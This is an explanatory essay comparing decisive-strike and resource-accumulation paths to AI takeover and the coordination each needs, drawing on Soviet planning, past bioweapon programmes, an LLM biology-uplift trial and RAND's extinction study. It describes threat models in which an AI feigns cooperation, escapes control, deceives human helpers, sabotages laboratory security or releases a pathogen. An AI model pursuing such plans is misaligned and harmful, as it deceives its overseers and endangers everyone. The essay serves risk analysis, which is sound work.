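# Decisive strikes and resource accumulation as paths to AI takeover, and the coordination each demands

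## What are the two paths to AI takeover?

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over what happens on Earth and people can no longer take that control back. Most discussion of it concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, under which a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Neither definition requires consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a system would have to be conscious to be a threat. Developers already train AI systems for complex strategic behaviour, whether or not those systems strategise consciously.

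A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the file can run many copies, or instances, of the model. A takeover by "one AI" could therefore involve a very large workforce, and the writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that the number of copies alone might be enough for a takeover. The copies start from the same weights, but one copy does not automatically know what another has just found out.

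*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the risk of takeover as the possibility that advanced AI might be "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) restates the usual argument about motive, which is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have some reason to seek them. The question here is what misaligned AI systems would need in order to gain and keep control if they wanted it, not how likely they are to want it.

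The literature describes two main paths to AI takeover. A decisive strike is a single technical act meant to quickly end humans' ability to resist, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. In resource accumulation, AI systems gradually gain money, property, computing power, positions of authority and allies until people can no longer overrule them.

### The decisive strike

The classic account comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his sixth chapter, sets out four phases. In the first, "pre-criticality", researchers build a seed AI, a system that can help to improve its own design. The second, recursive self-improvement, begins once the system becomes the main source of its own progress, and it leads to an intelligence explosion. In the third, covert preparation, the AI works out a robust long-term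 plan, behaves as its makers want, and escapes their control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the fourth phase, overt implementation, perhaps killing people at the outset so that nobody is left to oppose it.

Along the way, the system may acquire what Bostrom calls superpowers, which are abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. He lists six: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity would let the system earn money to spend on the takeover, so the best-known version of the decisive path already includes some accumulation as preparation.

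Bostrom calls the position from which such an AI could act a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2016) quote this definition in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* and lay the scenario out as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for nuclear plants to show which conditions must hold for an accident to happen. Their tree has six conditions, all of which must hold. Three concern the AI's goals: its designers fail to make them safe, the AI does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it. The other three concern ability: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the seed AI, and containment fails. In the model, Barrett and Baum assume that the AI has the decisive advantage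 once containment fails. At this level, the tree has no separate condition for what the AI would have to build or whose help it would need.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, still describes the path in much the same way. In MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the AI gives no cause for concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. Anything visible it does before then is probably meant to sow chaos or distract key people.

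The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defined a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that wrecked civilisation and lost its own power supply in the process would have passed Sotala's threshold without taking over.

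Some critics doubt that greater intelligence leads to power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to its comparison of superintelligence and humanity with a man and a mouse. Davis suggested that an elephant and a mouse might be the right comparison, since the elephant has a much larger brain but does not dominate the mouse.

In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reader proposed the Spanish conquests in America as a historical precedent, since a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down an empire of millions. Others replied that epidemic disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could find human factions to work with too. That is possible, but a conquest that depends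 on local allies is largely a work of diplomacy, and it needs far more participants, with far more varied interests, than a technical act that a few hundred people could carry out alone.

### Resource accumulation

The second path starts from ordinary business decisions. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described it as a route to a decisive advantage separate from a sudden leap in AI power. Firms automate work when a machine does it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors. As they automate more, the remaining tasks are those that require flexibility, which strengthens the incentive to develop more general AI and give it control. Systems that began as simple tools thus gain responsibilities until large parts of society depend on them, and the systems may not stay docile. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly argues that people in any decentralised setting have reason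 to empower AI because it cuts their costs and wins them market share.

Wealth alone may not be enough for an AI to take over. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* debated a trading program good enough to gather trillions of dollars. One thought the world would sooner close its stock markets for good than tolerate such dominance by a single actor. Another worried more about an AI that ran a conglomerate of self-driving trucks, ships and planes, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. Commenting under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still command only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He also thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with seizing theirs. Money and title deeds are claims that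 have value only while other people honour them. The definition of this path therefore includes offices and allies, and the path ends only when people cannot overrule the owner.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places the ways an AI could gain power on a spectrum. At one end, an AI starts with almost nothing, locked in a laboratory's test environment, and seizes all the power it later has. At the other, people have already handed AIs the running of companies, governments, courts and militaries before any AI misbehaves. Power that people gave freely makes later misbehaviour more effective. For example, an AI can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if it does most of the security work.

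Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control, but the definition of takeover used here includes power that people gave away freely and can no longer take back. In such cases, this path overlaps with gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government without any planned seizure.

### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

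The two paths to AI takeover are distinct from two well-known hypotheses with similar names, the decisive and the accumulative, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence would bring about such an outcome by causing "abrupt large-scale events". Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

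What accumulates on her second hypothesis is damage. She illustrates it with an imagined world of 2040, in which several harms build up side by side:

- Fabricated media and personalised propaganda have polluted public debate until rational discussion is nearly impossible.
- Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
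- Mass surveillance has worn away trust in institutions.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared at scale.

None of this requires an AI system to end up owning or governing anything. One analogy is climate change, where each emission looks minor but the sum may be irreversible. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds another in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. A financial crisis arises when a shock hits a web of banks that has slowly lost its resilience, and it doesn't need a single powerful bank manipulating the world economy. In her reading, decisive risk does need agents with centralised control over some means of destruction, as in nuclear war.

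Resource accumulation therefore fits neither hypothesis well, because it is gradual and need not end in collapse. If AI systems bought or persuaded their way into every important position, people might be unable to regain control even while shops stayed full and output rose. Damage can build up without any coordination, but AI systems that controlled factories and ministries would have to keep them working.

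### Speed and coordination

Published takeover scenarios differ in how suddenly AI capabilities rise, how many AI systems take part, whether those systems coordinate or compete, and when the result becomes irreversible. They do not divide into fast strikes by a single AI and slow accumulation by many.

In Bostrom's story, often called "brain in a box", a single system makes a sudden jump in capability. The AI researcher Andrew Critch's "flash economy" is nearly as quick, but several systems reach superintelligence within months of each other and agree to divide the Earth, and the space above it, into sectors. Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes two gradual failures, each involving many systems. In the first, people delegate more and more to AI systems that pursue poor proxies for what people want. In the second, the systems seek influence because it is useful to them, and a crisis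 lets them escape human control. In a further case, described by Kokotajlo, many systems spread through the economy without a sudden jump until one buys more hardware, improves itself faster and gets ahead of the rest.

| Scenario | Rise in capability | AI systems | Relations between them | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | None needed | The intelligence explosion |
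| Flash economy | Jump over several months | Several | Explicit agreement | About the second year, when the machine economy can defend itself |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | No agreement needed | No single moment |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Cooperation helps but is not essential | A shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack |
| Kokotajlo's case | Quick, without a jump | Many, then one | Competition | When the leader can defeat all opposition |

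Both fast and slow scenarios can involve one AI system or several, with varying degrees of coordination. Carlsmith dislikes the word "takeover" because it suggests a single joint effort, when many AIs with different motives could go rogue separately, keep fighting and trading among themselves, and still end up with all the power. One path can also lead to the other. Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power might find a way to leap further ahead.

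### A yardstick for coordination

Speed is a poor guide to how much joint action a path needs. The measure below, which is original to this reference, instead breaks a path's coordination demand into six parts.

1. The number of participants: how many people and AI copies must each do their part. A thousand copies of one model count as a thousand, since each has a task to fit to the others' tasks.
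2. The variety of inputs: how many different materials, machines and skills the path draws on. A ton of one chemical is easier to arrange than a kilogram each of a thousand.
3. Local knowledge: how much depends on facts that only people on the spot have, such as which pump sticks in cold weather. Tacit knowledge belongs here too, the skill that people have through practice and cannot fully write down.
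4. Human cooperation: how many people must help, knowingly or not, and for how long they must go on helping.
5. The duration of secrecy: how long the plan must stay hidden from those who could stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973 and warns that there might be very few detectable signs beforehand. Each further participant or month makes that harder to achieve.
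6. Upkeep afterwards: what must go on working once the AI systems have control. Chiefly this means the industrial base, the power, mines, factories, transport and repair work that keep computers and machines running.

A path may require very little on five of the six parts and still fail on the sixth, so the parts cannot be added up into a score. How much each part matters also depends on what the AI systems can do.

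Narrow priority projects and broad provision are the two ends of the scale. A narrow priority project has one checkable goal and first claim on the resources it needs. When a water main bursts under a high street, for example, the repair crew closes the road, calls in diggers and works through the night, and everyone can tell the job is done when the water runs again. Broad provision is the continuous supply of many different goods and services to many users with changing needs. Keeping the same town in groceries, for example, takes thousands of products from suppliers who mostly never meet, and the work never ends because customers keep buying and their demands keep changing. Broad provision faces what the economist Friedrich Hayek described as the knowledge problem. He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is dispersed among its members and that no single planner can gather it.

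## Why do command economies manage crash projects better than everyday supply?

In a command economy, a central authority decides what enterprises produce and who receives it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after a ruinous war and sent the first person into space in 1961, yet its citizens still queued for meat and shoes in the 1980s. Part of the explanation is the knowledge problem, an idea that came out of a long debate among economists over whether a state could plan an economy at all. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that without private owners to trade them, factories and machines would have no genuine prices, so a planner could not tell which use of them cost least. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, starting with arbitrary ones, then raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for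 goods in surplus.

### Hayek's tin example

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that economists had misdescribed the problem of allocating resources. Separate people hold the relevant facts in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, so finding the best allocation is not just a matter of logic, as it would be if one mind knew every resource, technique and preference. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a warehouse keeper knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies.

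The facts that everyday supply depends on quickly go out of date. Hayek held that economic problems arise only from change, and that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a ministry, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision.

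That person, however, knows little about the rest of the economy. Prices supply the missing information, as Hayek showed with the example of tin. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A firm that makes food cans needs to know only that tin costs more, and it looks for a thinner coating or another material. Demand for the substitute then raises the substitute's price, so its users economise too. Perhaps a handful of people know the original cause, while tens of thousands of others use less tin without anyone ordering them to. Hayek's point was that each participant has to know very little, not that these adjustments are perfect.

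### What faster computers leave unsolved

Lange returned to the dispute in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). In an economy with *n* goods, prices must satisfy *n* equations, each setting demand for one good equal to its supply. Both quantities depend on all the prices. Hayek and others had doubted that anyone could solve thousands of these equations. Lange answered that a computer would do it in less than a second, and he called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He argued that a computer would also avoid the market's time lags and business cycles, and would not make some people poorer while it searched for the right prices.

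He conceded that some processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check forecasts of consumer demand against real sales. He also argued that today's prices reflect today's conditions, so they are a poor guide to investments that will change those conditions. This argument for planning has held up better than his remark about speed. Nobody demanded television sets before there was a television industry. The atomic bomb is an extreme case, since a government in 1942 could not have used market prices to decide whether to build one.

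Computers are now vastly faster, so the objection about arithmetic has lost most of its force. But planners still need the right numbers to put into the equations, and these are hard to get. One reason is that some knowledge is tacit. A foundry worker may judge from the colour of the metal when to pour it but be unable to state the rule. A separate problem is that managers have incentives to misreport what they do know. Suppose a factory can make 100 pumps a month and its manager earns a bonus for beating the plan. If he reports a capacity of 80, he can make 90 and collect the bonus. He has good reason not to make 100, because the planners would then demand 100 next year.

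The economic historian Paul Gregory sees this conflict between planners and producers as a central cause of the Soviet system's failure, along with unreliable supplies and the planners' lack of knowledge. In his account, thousands of lesser "Stalins" managed the economy under the real one, and their conflict with the enterprises blocked reform for sixty years. The Hungarian economist János Kornai traced chronic shortage to what he called the soft budget constraint. A state enterprise that overspent could expect the state to rescue it. Its managers therefore had little reason to limit their requests for materials, and they hoarded what they got in case the next delivery failed.

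### How Soviet priority worked

Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* describes how, by the mid-1930s, the Soviet state owned the economy and allocated resources through administrative balances of materials, labour and finance. A balance for steel, for example, compared the expected supply with all the planned uses. When there was not enough, priority determined which users received less than planned.

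Military production usually came first. According to estimates cited in Harrison's *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War*, Soviet civilian industrial output grew 2.6-fold between 1928 and 1941, while munitions output grew 70-fold. Weapons suited a command economy because military inspectors worked inside the arms factories and could refuse a tank that did not run, whereas a shopper who refused badly made boots often went without.

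A single checkable goal also let managers set aside normal procedure. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison, 2008) describes a tank plant in Chelyabinsk that needed a heavy press in the autumn of 1941. Everyone involved knew the goal and could see whether the press was working. The managers brought in camp beds and food so that people could work without the usual breaks, and the press was running within a fortnight, compared with the four to six months that installation would have taken in peacetime.

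Priority was also wasteful, and the leadership accepted this. Soviet factories produced nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but much of this stock proved unusable or was lost as soon as Germany invaded. Harrison nevertheless argues that the factories learned mass production through this effort. By 1943 they were delivering weapons at three fifths of the average 1940 unit cost.

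Some of the waste comes from the priority rule itself. Hildebrandt and Staugaard (1991), in *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy*, compared a model economy run by priority with a "marginalist" one, which weighs the value of a little more of each good. A shock to any sector left resources idle in the non-priority sector, and final output was never higher than in the marginalist model. Suppose a tank factory and a tractor factory each need 50 bearings a day, and supply falls from 100 to 80. The tank factory still gets 50, which leaves 30 for the tractor factory, so two fifths of the tractor factory's lathes and workers sit idle, even if a few extra tractors would be worth more than the last few tanks.

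Farmers and consumers absorbed the shortfall. During the First World War, Russian peasants decided how much of their grain to eat and how much to sell, and the towns got what was left. As industry turned to munitions, it made fewer goods that peasants wanted to buy, so they sold less grain, and urban hunger helped bring down the government. Under Stalin's collectivisation, which merged small farms into large ones under state control, the state took its share first and the peasants lived on the remainder. Millions died of hunger in the 1930s as a result. But during the Second World War, the army and the cities kept eating, except in besieged Leningrad.

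Command economies achieve the goals of their crash projects, but partly by putting the burden on people who have no say. Harrison judges that the Soviet economy was not a success by the standards of productivity and welfare, although permanent mobilisation let it "punch above its economic weight" militarily for half a century.

### Two bombs and a Moon rocket

The United States had a market economy but ran its own atomic programme largely by command. The Manhattan Project had the highest available priority for scarce materials. When copper for its electromagnets ran short, the Treasury lent it more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to use instead. Its managers built plants for several ways of making bomb material at once because they did not know which would work, and in 1944 they abandoned a bomb design after finding it would not work with plutonium. A test explosion in the New Mexico desert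 in July 1945 showed that they had succeeded.

In August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee under his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to build an atomic bomb. Soviet scientists had an advantage over the Americans because they already knew that a bomb was possible and had details of the American design from spies. Their first bomb followed that design closely. The project still required a new uranium industry, with mines in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and prisoners did much of the construction. Meanwhile, the rest of the country was desperately poor. Harrison estimates that the famine of 1946 killed between 1 million and 1.5 million people.

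| | Manhattan Project | Soviet atomic project |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About three years, 1942–45 | Four years, 1945–49 |
| Workforce | About 130,000 at the peak | 330,000 to 460,000 in 1950, by a CIA estimate that includes miners in Eastern Europe |
| Cost | About $2 billion at the time | No dependable figure, because the state set prices and used forced labour |
| Share of the economy | About 0.25% of national output over 1942–45, and 0.4% in the peak year | Share of output unknown; the workforce was equal to roughly half a percent of all Soviet workers |

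Both projects were enormous for a single organisation but small compared with a national economy, and neither required its planners to decide how much bread a town needed.

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, had an equally checkable goal and failed. Soviet leaders approved a landing programme only in 1964, three years after President Kennedy committed the United States to one, and then divided money and talent among rival design bureaus. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, quarrelled with the country's leading maker of rocket engines over which fuel to use, and turned to a firm that had mostly built aircraft engines. The first stage needed 30 engines, and the programme never built a stand to test-fire the complete stage on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the government cancelled the rocket in 1974. Apollo, which was also a state project, had far more money and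 tested its stages on the ground before flight.

The N1's late start, the rival programmes and the missing test stand all came before its first launch, so the evidence that it lacked priority does not depend on its failure. Without such independent evidence, one could defend the theory against any counterexample by saying that the failed project never had priority. The N1 also shows that a checkable goal helps little by itself. Engineers can see that a rocket has exploded above the launch pad, but they may still need years of testing to find out why.

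### The crisis of 1942

The Soviet war effort shows what happens when a priority project becomes too large for the economy supporting it. By 1942 the country had put more than 60% of its output into the war, and invasion had cut total output by a third, according to Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*. Munitions production soared while the output of steel, fuel, electric power and food plunged. On one collective farm near Moscow, eight or ten women at a time harnessed themselves to the plough. Arms factories risked standing idle for lack of metal, power or food for their workers. Some plants moved east in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they lacked workers.

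Harrison describes the danger in terms of two minimums: the military spending needed to replace the army's losses, and the civilian spending needed to keep the population and the stock of machines and buildings from shrinking. He conjectures that Soviet output in 1942 could not cover both. The government met the military minimum and let the civilian side shrink. Investment did not cover wear and tear, and at least 2,000 civilians a day probably died prematurely.

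His model also explains how such an economy can suddenly collapse. Each citizen chooses whether to serve the war effort or steal from it. Service becomes less rewarding as more people steal, because output falls and defeat becomes more likely. Theft is rewarding when thieves are few, less so as goods run out and punishment becomes more likely, and rewarding again near defeat, when thieves can hope the enemy will let them keep what they took. A country can therefore survive a moderate amount of theft, but past a threshold everyone does better by stealing and the war effort collapses. Territorial losses had pushed the Soviet Union towards that threshold. Stalin deterred people from crossing it by threatening collaborators with death, and Hitler unintentionally helped him by offering ordinary Russians almost nothing.

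Harrison has no doubt that the Soviet economy was near collapse, though he admits that nobody can measure how near. He writes that, after rapid mobilisation, the second requirement of the war was "not to mobilize too much". Relief came from victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and from Allied aid, not from planning. The aid added about 5% to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10% in each of the next two years. The government could let the civilian economy grow again only once the pressure had eased.

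A crash project depends on a broad economy that other people run. The Manhattan Project could have priority over other users of resources because it took only a fraction of a percent of American output, and millions of farmers, miners and railway workers carried on without knowing that it existed. Such priority works only while the project is small relative to the economy. Once the war took most of what the Soviet Union produced, making steel for tanks competed with producing the coal and food that steelmaking depended on, and an order to put tanks first was no longer enough to decide what to produce. A crash project can therefore score low on variety of inputs and local knowledge on the six-part yardstick, because its suppliers handle both.

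### Could AI make central control work?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI that can do all the cognitive work people do would weaken Hayek's case. They expect it to turn local knowledge, including skills that workers never wrote down, into data that headquarters can hold, and to let headquarters process far more of that data at once.

Their model has a headquarters and a number of local managers, for example in a chain of cafés. Everyone can put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat, and people put in more effort when they own the assets that make it pay. If the knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, total value is higher when the manager owns the café, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of property. If headquarters can acquire the knowledge, the answer depends on four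 quantities:

- N is the number of local units, and K is the number that headquarters can process.
- λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the value of their effort that managers could realise alone.

Central ownership is more efficient whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, an α of one half and a headquarters that can process only 20 cafés, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better if joint direction makes effort more than 7.5 times as valuable. If headquarters can process all 100, a factor of just over 1.5 is enough. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

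Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mainly from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each branch when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The four largest American retail firms had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40% today. This fits the argument, but most of it happened before modern AI. Market share is also a loose measure of who makes decisions, because a large chain can leave many of them to its branches.

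A follower of Hayek would answer that Walmart plans inside a market. Its buyers learn what milk and lorries cost from competing suppliers, and its sales data are informative because customers can shop elsewhere. A single owner of all the shops and their suppliers would lose both sources of information. Past sales records are also of little use in a situation that has never arisen before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept part of this, noting that AI handles rare cases less well than common ones, that messages take time to travel, and that machines may themselves create more contingencies for a planner to consider. But they expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

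Misreporting gets less attention in their model, and it may be where AI would differ most from a Soviet ministry. Workers who expect a system to learn their skills and then replace them have good reason to withhold some of what they know. Copies of one AI model might have no such reason, though whether they would report honestly to one another is an empirical question. Even honest copies would need sensors or people to detect physical problems such as a sticking pump.

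Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose testing whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. Positive results would support their prediction, but firms can also grow through market power or because only large companies can afford the systems. A company could run a better test by giving every branch the same AI, letting local managers overrule it in half of them, and comparing the two groups when a supplier fails or a flood closes the roads. If the centrally run branches did as well in conditions nobody had planned for, Hayek's argument about the person on the spot would be much weaker. Testing his argument about prices would require an AI planner to run a large group of firms that made most of their own inputs, without access to outside prices for those inputs.

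## Could a decisive strike be a narrow technical project?

The case for a narrow technical project is that nearly all the difficulty lies in thinking, which a superintelligent system could do without help. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In MIRI's edited version, he claims that a capable enough system with a reasonable connection to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

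In his usual example, the system gets onto the internet and orders custom-made biological molecules from a supplier. It then bribes or persuades one person, who doesn't know that an AI is involved, to combine them. The result is a microscopic factory that builds further machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. This plan scores low on all six parts of the yardstick because it needs only a few suppliers and one helper, and the self-copying machines take the place of the industrial base.

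Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would do at least as well as in this story and might find a better plan, so showing that these particular machines could not work would not refute him. But any plan of this kind assumes the AI can get a radically new design almost right with very little testing. Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks a smarter mind needs less evidence. An experiment with two equally likely outcomes can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten perfectly chosen experiments could pick out the right design from 1,024 candidates. He also recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, an objection heard less often since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

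Those ten experiments would still have to happen in a laboratory, and the right design would have to be among the 1,024. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, and no such collection exists for self-copying machines. A newer result suggests that design still depends on testing. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Skilled people tested about 300 designs and found 16 that worked, which is impressive for machine-written genomes but still means that more than nine in ten failed.

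Yudkowsky himself accepts that a friendly AI with the task of destroying the world's AI chips would not get a thousand failed tries, "because people will notice". A hostile AI would face the same limit.

### What past biological programmes needed

Writers on AI takeover discuss an engineered pandemic more than any other strike, partly because a pathogen spreads on its own once released. But someone must first obtain materials, produce the pathogen, test it and work out how to deliver it. These jobs take different skills, and well-funded groups have failed at them.

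The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had around 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its assets range from several hundred million dollars to $1 billion. A small team led by a member with graduate training in biology did the work. The cult attempted several biological attacks, but none is known to have killed anyone. In 1993, neighbours of one of its Tokyo buildings complained of a foul smell, but officials did not recognise that it came from an attempted attack until years later. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, concluded that the cult had found chemical weapons easier than biological ones. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

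The Soviet Union had far greater resources than Aum. In the 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid weapons research behind vaccine and drug production. It grew to more than 30,000 staff at dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet biological programme spent close to $1 billion a year near the end. Unlike Aum, the Soviet programme produced weapons, but the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas judged Biopreparat's results modest for the effort.

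Secrecy was part of the reason. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that security rules kept Soviet teams from learning from one another. One new plant needed several years to reproduce what another Soviet plant already made, even though it had the written instructions and some of the original specialists. Secrecy did help hide the work from outsiders. A leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the government blamed bad meat until 1992.

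Research on nuclear laboratories also found that written instructions were not enough. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed bomb designers for a 1995 paper and concluded that much of their skill was tacit. They argued that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb and have to work much of it out again. They noted that later bomb projects took about as long as the first, even when they had its results. The Soviet project, for example, was no quicker than the Manhattan Project, even though it had designs stolen from it.

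Copies of an AI model could avoid some of Biopreparat's troubles, because they could share complete records without a ministry's rivalries and security clearances. But they could not share a skill that nobody had recorded. An AI would need either robots good enough to learn the skill by practice or people who already had it. Thousands of legitimate laboratories employ such people, but the AI would have to deceive them for as long as it needed them, and they are better placed than most to notice what they are making.

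### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure whether AI can talk an untrained person through laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and summer 2025's leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without human help on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. The organisers stated only the goal of each task, so participants had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

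Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. The LLM group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (making success less likely) to 2.62 times. People with LLMs also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because videos can show physical technique.

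The trial does not show that LLMs were useless. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to succeed, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the people who finished did not show they could carry out a whole project.

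Participants faced obstacles other than a lack of manual skill. Growing cells was easier than the team had expected, even though specialists regard it as a skill learned from a mentor. On one of the harder tasks, the LLMs often gave participants wrong information about which materials to use. A better model could correct that kind of mistake even if the novice's manual skill did not improve.

Newer models know more. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models to check its assessment against.

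Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field has concentrated too much on whether AI can help novices. That criticism seems right for AI takeover, because an AI with money could hire trained people. A better test would measure how much an AI adds to a competent team and whether the team realises what it is working on.

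### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

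It considered three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible route to extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too widely spread.
- **A pandemic.** The team could not rule out extinction. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
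- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

In every case, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. The last is a serious problem for an AI that uses a pandemic. The RAND team, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), writes that after enough deaths "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down".

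The scenario RAND found most clearly lethal is also the least like a narrow technical project. It requires a few hundred megatons of chemicals, which is less than the world's annual plastic production but would still take a large chemical industry to make. Somebody would have to build the plants, supply them for years and deceive the inspectors. The goal is simple and checkable, like that of the Soviet war economy in 1942, but the work would draw on much of the surrounding economy.

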